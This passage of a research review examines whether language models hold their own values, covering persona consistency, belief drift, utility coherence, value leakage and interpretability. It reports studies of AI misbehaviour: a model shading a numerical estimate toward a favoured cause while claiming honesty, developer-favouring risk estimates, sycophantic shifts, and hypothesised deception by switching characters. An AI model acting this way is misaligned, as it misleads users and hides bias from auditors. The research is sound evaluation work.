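A model can also fail to adopt a role in the first place. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Gemma 4 model played the personas, and another model judged which values they expressed. By the stricter of two standards, only 32% to 45% of the personas expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. Just 2% to 6% changed position later.

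The method partly explains the low figure for later change. Atif and colleagues compared each persona's first two conversations with its full history, which included those two and averaged only about six conversations. Each new conversation also began with a summary of earlier ones, so no model had to maintain a persona through one very long transcript.

Many personas ended up in the traditional, survival-oriented corner of the survey's map, whereas The Economist placed most models in the opposite corner, so the personas did not simply revert to the models' usual values. However, discussions of wages and pensions involve economic security, which a judge could mistake for an outlook centred on survival. The details of the persona also mattered. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic description and kept only the assigned values, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44% to 71%, though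 they tried this on only 82 personas.

### The same persona in different tasks

A model assigned an ideology may express it clearly in a questionnaire but not in small talk. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. The political personas combined left or right economic views with libertarian or authoritarian social views. Each model answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, replied to single questions and took part in short dialogues. The researchers measured consistency by entropy, scaled from 0, when every response expresses the same trait, to 1, when the responses split evenly. This measure is one minus the concentration index that Lee and colleagues used for moral foundations.

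The models' average entropy on politics ranged from 0.36 to 0.70 with political personas and from 0.71 to 0.92 with other personas, so assigning a political position made the responses more consistent. But happy and sad personas were much more consistent in mood (0 to 0.26), and occupational personas were usually more consistent in occupation (0.21 to 0.42).

Qwen2.5 averaged 0.41 on politics with political personas, but its scores varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.46. This suggests a pattern closer to perfect consistency in three tasks and an even split between sides in the other two than to 92% of responses taking the same side in every task. Either pattern would produce about the same average.

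The models answered most consistently in surveys, essays and posts, and least consistently when asked conversational questions about jobs, family, romance and music. Reusens and colleagues counted neutral responses as inconsistent, but a model playing a right-wing libertarian has no particular reason to mention taxes when asked what music it likes. The inconsistency in conversation therefore comes mostly from answers that don't mention politics, and it doesn't show that the models changed sides.

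The model's answers were slightly more consistent in the dialogues than on single questions, apparently because a second reply gave it more room to express its persona. The dialogues had only one follow-up, so they are too short to show whether a political persona fades.

### Discussion, reading and action

Models can also change position when nobody has assigned them a framework. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. In one task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a potentially unsafe request. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure before answering survey questions on topics such as gun control.

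The researchers measured action by giving the models tasks in which each choice implied a position. For example, someone who supports veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

| Model | Debate, stated belief | Debate, action | Reading, stated belief | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
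| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

After debates, the models' actions changed as well as their stated beliefs. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated beliefs, while the other three models showed the opposite pattern. These are overall percentages, so they don't show whether a model that changed its stated belief about a particular dilemma also acted differently in that dilemma. In a separate test of GPT-5 and Claude, stated beliefs shifted early in a persuasive conversation, while changes in action became more common as it went on.

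Some of the smaller figures could be ordinary variation, as they are no larger than the 13% difference Lopez-Sola and colleagues found between two runs of one model. But reading a text consistently moved stated beliefs towards its politics, which random variation wouldn't do.

The models may have adopted a general outlook from the text, though, rather than being persuaded by arguments on particular issues such as gun control. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question and found that the shifts mostly remained. After reading conservative books, for instance, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers in this smaller test with the full text, and between 83% and 90% with the relevant sentences hidden.

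Models can keep a changed opinion after the conversation moves to another subject. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, argued against three small models' opinions, asked eight unrelated questions, and then asked for the opinions again. GPT-4.1 nano kept its changed opinions about three-quarters of the time, Mistral NeMo about nine times in ten, and Llama 3.1 almost always.

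But persuasive tactics caused at most part of this. GPT-4.1 nano made lasting changes in 52% of trials without a tactic and in 63% to 69% with one. Llama made them in 87% of trials without a tactic and in only 66% to 81% with one. A model that changes its opinion more often without a persuasive tactic probably either complied with something else in the exchange or never had a firm opinion.

Persuasion is just as hard to tell from sycophancy when a user argues for a view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* also tracked 300 conversations over five turns and found that models kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. When the simulated user took a side, the model came to share the user's verdict in 44% of conversations. The paper counts this as sycophancy, but the user may also have given good reasons. A test could separate the two by having the user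 switch sides without giving a reason, as Yusuf does in the table.

### Returning to the default position

There seems to be no published test of whether a model that has reasoned at length within an ideology or religion returns to its default position when the instruction is removed but the conversation is kept. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the discussion or reading and leave open how long the changes last. The closest experiments concern a model's identity and its answers to factual questions.

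A software fault led to the experiment on identity. "Paul", a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly began referring to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports that the software supplied the persona's instructions only at the start of a session, so later turns kept the conversation but not the instructions.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. After a single automated status check without the persona's instructions, all ten sessions went wrong in some way, and in eight the model clearly treated Paul as a third party. After a rich conversation with a person, none of 20 sessions did. The model resumed the Paul persona in every session where he restored the instructions.

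An agent that seems to have recovered its persona may not have. Some of the affected agents resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them, but when asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had their instructions. This suggests that a model could also keep talking like an adherent after it has stopped making an adherent's value judgments. To test whether it has returned to the standpoint, researchers need to ask it direct questions as well as read the conversation.

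The experiment doesn't cleanly test whether the model returns to a trained default, because the underlying software's long system prompt remained in place. When the model called itself Claude, it may have taken the name partly from that prompt. Fraile Navarro also didn't ask about Paul's values.

The experiment on factual answers found much less return. In Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. The remaining effect is

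$$\Delta=p^{\text{after}}(w)-p^{\text{clean}}(w)$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer, $p^{\text{after}}$ is its probability after the withdrawal, and $p^{\text{clean}}$ is its probability in a fresh conversation. This is the distance from return, measured on the probability of one answer. On a difficult benchmark, $\Delta$ was still 0.27 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters after the user asked it to ignore the earlier pressure.

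Shnaidman tested seven small and mid-sized open models on two benchmarks, for 14 model-benchmark combinations. Retractions, system messages and self-checking each restored the original behaviour in only two or three combinations, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. Adding trusted evidence for the correct answer raised average accuracy from 37% to 93%. No comparable evidence could settle whether charging interest is wrong, so a moral position might be harder to restore than a factual one.

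These results may be consistent with Fraile Navarro's. In both experiments, text still in the conversation affected what the model did next. A rich exchange in which the model had spoken as Paul kept it speaking as Paul, and repeated claims about a wrong answer kept that answer more probable.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers preliminary evidence of how an adopted standpoint persists. Its experiment altered only the stored internal activity for a model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, and the persona in the model's next reply changed. A model that has argued as a jurist for an hour may therefore continue to do so after the prompt is removed, even if its values have not changed. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in stories, does not rule out a similar carryover. It removes a character's description at one decision point, but a model that still had the description wrote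 the story up to that point.

A model's default position can also move during a conversation when it has not been assigned a framework. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that three open models often drifted away from their usual assistant persona in long conversations about philosophy or therapy, but generally not in conversations about coding. If a model gives a rating of 5 instead of 3 after an hour as a Muslim jurist, some of that difference could come from spending an hour talking about right and wrong. It should therefore be compared with a model that has discussed interest on loans for just as long without playing a jurist.

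## What the results imply about a model's own values

Prompting a model with an ideology can change its answers a lot, but its answers to some moral questions hardly change whichever persona it plays. One could conclude from such results that models have no values, that they have values of their own, or that answers given in a role can't settle the question. The argument for each conclusion has at least one weak premise.

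### Variation as evidence against values

The case against values runs as follows:

1. A model's answers to moral questions vary with the prompt.
2. If the model had value commitments, its answers would not vary in this way.
3. Therefore the model has no value commitments.

The first premise is less secure than it was in 2024, because recent models mostly keep their verdicts when a question is only reworded. But the task in which a question is asked can still change their answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choices between countries (such as which has better vibes) and between outcomes (such as saving lives or receiving money). The models chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, none of which assigned them a worldview. In Llama 3.3, changing the task significantly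 changed the choices between countries in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30.

The second premise is false of people, whose answers can vary even when they have values of their own. A barrister may defend one burglar on Monday and prosecute another on Tuesday, and a teacher may present the case for Marxism in one lesson and for free markets in the next. We don't infer that they have no opinions about burglary or markets. People's answers also vary when they aren't playing a part. American pollsters have long found much more support for spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", though many of the people they ask surely care about poverty.

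Someone who accepts the argument could reply that we can learn what the barrister thinks outside court, from how she votes and what she tells her friends, whereas a model never answers without a prompt. Even a bare question is a context of its own. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models favoured the Global North more with no stated task than they did on average across the five conditions.

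*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) supports this reply by describing a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the roles it plays. It is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. At each point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new reply rules some of them out.

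In their example, a user playing twenty questions asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks about it for a while, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had thought of a violin at the start would say "a violin" every time.

The same check works for moral judgements, and recent models often pass it. In most of the medical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, for example, the typical model gave the same recommendation nearly every time. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and say it is unclear how far their account applies after further training.

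An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that further training does make a difference. They wrote the start of a user's message, in which the user promises to flip a coin and requests one task for heads and another for tails. One was a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, such as a probability problem about dice, and the other was one it tends to avoid, such as a script for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped at "it came up", and the model continued it. When heads led to the dice problem and tails to the poisoning script, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 versions, half of which swapped heads and tails. The base model gave both results about equal probability.

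Although the model was writing the user's words here rather than the assistant's, its preference still affected the text. Marks and colleagues note that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. In either case, post-training had given the model a preference that the base model lacked.

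A narrower version of the second premise is more plausible. Variation in a model's answers counts against a commitment when the change in the prompt gives no reason for a different answer and doesn't ask the model to speak for someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none otherwise. This is good evidence against a settled view on this trade-off, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may have chosen what a pupil or a video presenter would argue. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed guess about what the user expects.

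### Persistence as evidence for values

The opposite argument starts from the answers that don't change:

1. Some of a model's answers persist under every persona.
2. What persists under every persona is the model's own.
3. Therefore the model has values of its own.

"Every persona" is too strong. Concern for care and fairness persisted across random characters, but the score for care fell sharply when models played a sceptical statistician. The argument still works with "most personas".

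The problem is the second premise. Nearly everyone condemns cruelty, so a model that portrays people accurately will condemn it in almost every role. A widely shared value can still be one's own, as most people's dislike of cruelty is. But a model that cares about cruelty would give the same answers as one that only predicts what people say about it, so we can't tell from the answers which one we have.

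Persistent answers can also come from response habits, such as Llama 3's tendency to pick whichever option came second. Researchers can cancel that habit by reversing the options, but only if they have thought of it. A model may also persist because it can't play the assigned character, which doesn't show that it holds a conviction. Researchers can check for this by asking the model which answer the character would give. If it can identify that answer but still gives a different one, inability is a poor explanation. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, though, the models that stuck to their trained answer mostly couldn't identify the alternative.

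### Preferences that fit together

A better argument for values relies on how a model's choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then looked for a single ranking that would account for each model's choices. Each outcome $i$ gets an average utility $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$. The gap between two outcomes, relative to their combined spread, is

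$$z_{ij}=\frac{m_i-m_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}$$

and a normal curve converts this gap into the probability that the model prefers $i$ to $j$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 84%.

The fit improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

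Some of this coherence is easy to achieve. Almost anyone would rank a cure for Alzheimer's above receiving $100, and $100 above a nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes of this kind and found that rankings from different writing tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. Even so, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The changes were smallest for world events and larger for animals and human lives.

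In the new results, the rate at which a model exchanges one outcome for another was also 2.47 times as high in the highest of five contexts as in the lowest, for the median pair of outcomes. The average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. These figures come from ratios of fitted utilities, not from numbers of lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, based on how its preferences changed with quantity. The new results cast doubt on the precision of such numbers but do not provide corrected ones.

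The models also agreed with one another more as they became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If every large model has learned much the same ranking from much the same text, the ranking may reflect what the models learned about people rather than values of their own.

In Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, the test of coherence is whether preferences extend to new cases. Suppose a model would rather Yusuf's sister got an interest-free loan than that the local library got a grant. If the loan also lets her postpone payments in a bad month, the model should prefer it to the library's grant at least as often. The researchers made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes on one outcome and one alternative if

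$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7$$

where $p_t$ is how often it chooses version $t$ over the alternative.

GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. Ajayi and colleagues have shown that the preferences are patchy but far from random, since a single small dip is enough to fail and seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average. They also checked their ladders with GPT-5.5, whose judgment of which version was better had to match theirs. A model that failed may sometimes have had a different standard from GPT-5.5 for what makes an outcome attractive.

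### Answers in a role as performances

A third argument sets aside everything a model says in character:

1. An answer given in an assigned role is a performance.
2. A performance is no evidence about the performer's own commitments.
3. Therefore answers given in a role are no evidence about a model's commitments either way.

The first premise may be too broad. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant is a character that post-training selects and refines. If so, the model's default position is also a performance, and the premise would imply that nothing a model writes is evidence of its values.

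Marks and colleagues distinguish what a character does from what it acts out on request. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Likewise, the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code largely disappears if the training prompts explicitly request such code. On this account, "the model's own values" means the Assistant's values, and the Assistant is performing when it plays a villain on request.

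They are unsure how complete the account is. A model might also have learned to switch between characters to pursue a goal that none of them has. For instance, it could deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics by switching to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be honest in saying it didn't know, so the deception would be in the switch.

The second premise fails because some performances are more revealing than others. How much an answer $a$ should change our minds depends on how much more likely it is from a committed model ($C$) than from an uncommitted one ($N$):

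$$\frac{P(C\mid a)}{P(N\mid a)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(a\mid C)}{P(a\mid N)}$$

Suppose a committed model and an uncommitted one, told to play a poisoner, would both boast about the crime 95% of the time. The last fraction is then 1, and the boast is no evidence of which model we have. Now suppose the user asks the poisoner for a recipe that would work. If the committed model refuses 90% of the time and the uncommitted one 30%, a refusal triples the odds that the model is committed. These numbers are invented, but we likewise learn little about a human actor's values from his lines and more from what he refuses to do on stage.

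One of Marks and colleagues' examples is weak evidence about a model's own values. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a line about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so Claude was most likely completing a familiar story.

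Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can harm someone even while only playing a part. The argument that a model is only playing a part therefore concerns what its answers reveal about its values, and gives no reason to excuse its behaviour.

### Judgements that nobody asked for

If scripted answers are weak evidence of a model's own values, then values that affect its work without being asked for should be stronger evidence. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects by changing one detail of a prompt that should not affect the answer. In one task, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule.

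Most models' estimates leaned towards whichever side helped the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million to help the cause. In its summarised reasoning, the model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and then 41 million, while repeatedly saying it was being honest. Its final answer was 36 million.

This could still be a kind of sycophancy, since the user presumably hopes that the good cause will win, and a Qwen model reasoned that way. Sycophancy is less likely to explain another result. When a user considering an investment asked for the probability that the AI bubble would pop, Claude models gave a lower figure if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

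In a third task, the researchers first asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models to choose at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to randomise. Here a stated preference predicted behaviour in a different task, as one would expect of a commitment. Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue these values everywhere, and many of the biases were small. When a prompt asked for fair ratings, Claude's coding agent stopped favouring answers labelled as coming from certain models, but OpenAI's did not.

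### Conduct at a cost

It is easiest to believe that people hold a value when they give something up for it. For a model, that has to be something it otherwise pursues, such as following instructions or completing a task. The giraffe estimates meet this condition because the models gave up accuracy, which the user had asked for.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first used forced choices to rank seven models' preferences among outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model won. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared pairs of entries.

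| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, or no prize | 40.5% |

Offering preferred prizes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although they could evidently do better when told to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other settings. That seems right for these preferences, but the prizes were poorly suited to revealing a moral commitment. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both prizes saved lives and differed only in whose lives they saved. A conscientious translator would take the same care whichever charity benefited. The models did worse work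 for harmful prizes, which suggests that they do respond when a cause is bad, perhaps because training made them reluctant. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Another way to give choices consequences is to make the model do what it chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, did this with 20 models. When the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, models were more inclined to choose the shorter of two lists than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. When they could choose which of two questions to answer, all 20 avoided ethical judgements. They also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty for such a question was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess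 ratings, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{310/400}}\approx0.14$$

When a model chooses a question in this experiment, it gives up only the other question, so the choice has consequences but no obvious downside. But the result matters for how to read moral surveys, which require opinions from models that choose to explain a concept or fix a computer instead when they can. A reluctance to judge may be one of these models' most stable dispositions, and a forced-choice questionnaire can't record it.

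### Refusals within a role

A refusal in character is informative about a model's own values when the role gives the model every reason to comply. Marks and colleagues report an extreme case, in which the text contained no assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, without the markers of a conversation. Claude always changed the subject, whereas a pure text predictor would have continued the instructions.

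A filter that blocks certain content no matter who is speaking could produce the same result, and they mention that post-training may have installed something like one. As with other refusals, distinguishing such a filter from a commitment would require testing the model on both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming.

### Directions in the network

Since a model's outputs can be explained in several ways, some researchers look at its internal activity. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. Marks and colleagues add that such patterns exist for traits including "evil" and sycophancy, and that strengthening a pattern produces the corresponding behaviour. The patterns therefore cause the behaviour rather than just accompany it.

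However, system prompts, examples in the conversation and further training also affect the same patterns. An "evil" pattern may be active because training has corrupted the model or because a user has asked for a villain. In GPT-4o, a pattern that drives broad misbehaviour after bad training is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. A model needs to represent cruelty to write a cruel character, so the representation alone is not evidence about the model's own values.

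Moral theories raise the same difficulty. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, found pathways associated with utilitarianism and deontology in three small, older models. They weakened the pathways for one theory while the model judged everyday dilemmas, then measured how strongly it favoured the other. Their score uses the moment when the model has written "From a" and is about to name a theory:

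$$U=\frac{p_{\text{uti}}}{p_{\text{uti}}+p_{\text{deo}}}$$

where $p_{\text{uti}}$ and $p_{\text{deo}}$ are the probabilities of the first token of each theory's name.

| Model | No intervention | Steered to utilitarianism | Steered to deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5 | 58% | 89% | 16% |

All three models leaned towards utilitarianism by default, and all three could be moved to deontology. However, steering Vicuna towards utilitarianism made it less utilitarian than it was without steering. The score is the probability of the first token of a theory's name, and Yuan and colleagues selected part of each pathway because it pointed towards that token. They also report a supportive human evaluation, but the main figures show control over which theory a model cites. A model could cite one theory and still choose the action that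 the other recommends.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This is unsurprising on any account of a model's values, because a network that reliably produces an assistant's choices has to carry information about them somewhere. The same network can presumably also rank outcomes as Gandalf or Sauron would. To show that a model endorses a value, a researcher would need to find a representation of it that is active when nobody has raised the subject, and show that changing this representation alters the model's behavior in tasks that never mention the value. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues on distrust of people comes closest to this so far.

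### Auditing a model's values

An auditor who gives a model one questionnaire with no stated task learns how the model answers in that setting and perhaps little else. Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting any claim about a model's values together with the contexts in which it was tested. An audit of a model that will write news summaries should include that task, and the range of results across tasks is as important as the average.

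Asking a model for its principles and checking whether it follows them has limits too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the guiding principles three models named with the choices they made in detailed scenarios, but had to leave Claude out because it was mostly neutral when asked directly. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models had no reason to think their decisions were real.

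Paired prompts avoid both problems because they need neither a stated principle nor an obvious moral question. An auditor changes the company, the party or the beneficiary, keeps everything else the same, and compares many answers. A single answer isn't enough, because an estimate of 36 million giraffe spots looks unbiased until the auditor compares it with the model's estimate when the bet is reversed. Reading the model's reasoning can't replace this comparison, since Claude's reasoning in that task included a denial of the bias that the comparison revealed.

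### Deploying a model with a persona

A company that gives a model a religious or political persona can't assume that the persona's values will govern everything the model does. Suppose a Muslim finance app recommends that Yusuf invest in his sister's bakery as a partner, and he asks how likely he is to lose money. The app may explain the law of *riba* perfectly and still estimate a higher chance of loss than it would for an ordinary investment on identical terms. Betley and colleagues didn't test personas, so nobody knows whether a persona would remove such a bias, leave it in place or add one of its own. The company can test its app for this bias by asking for the same estimate with only the name of the contract changed.

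An evaluation should also test what the model refuses while playing a persona. Anthropic intends Claude's principles to stay the same in any role, but that doesn't show that they do, and other developers' models may behave differently. A pastor persona that handles doctrine well might respond worse than the default assistant to a user who mentions suicide, or might refuse harmless questions about medicine. The tests need to include long conversations and practical tasks as well as questions of faith, since a role can fade as a conversation goes on or fail to carry over to practical tasks.

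Users also need to know about the persona. A voter who asks a party's chatbot about rent control can allow for its slant if the party has disclosed it, but can't allow for a slant that comes from the underlying model, which the party may not know about either. A party or church that wants to vouch for its chatbot's advice therefore has to test the factual estimates as carefully as the doctrine.
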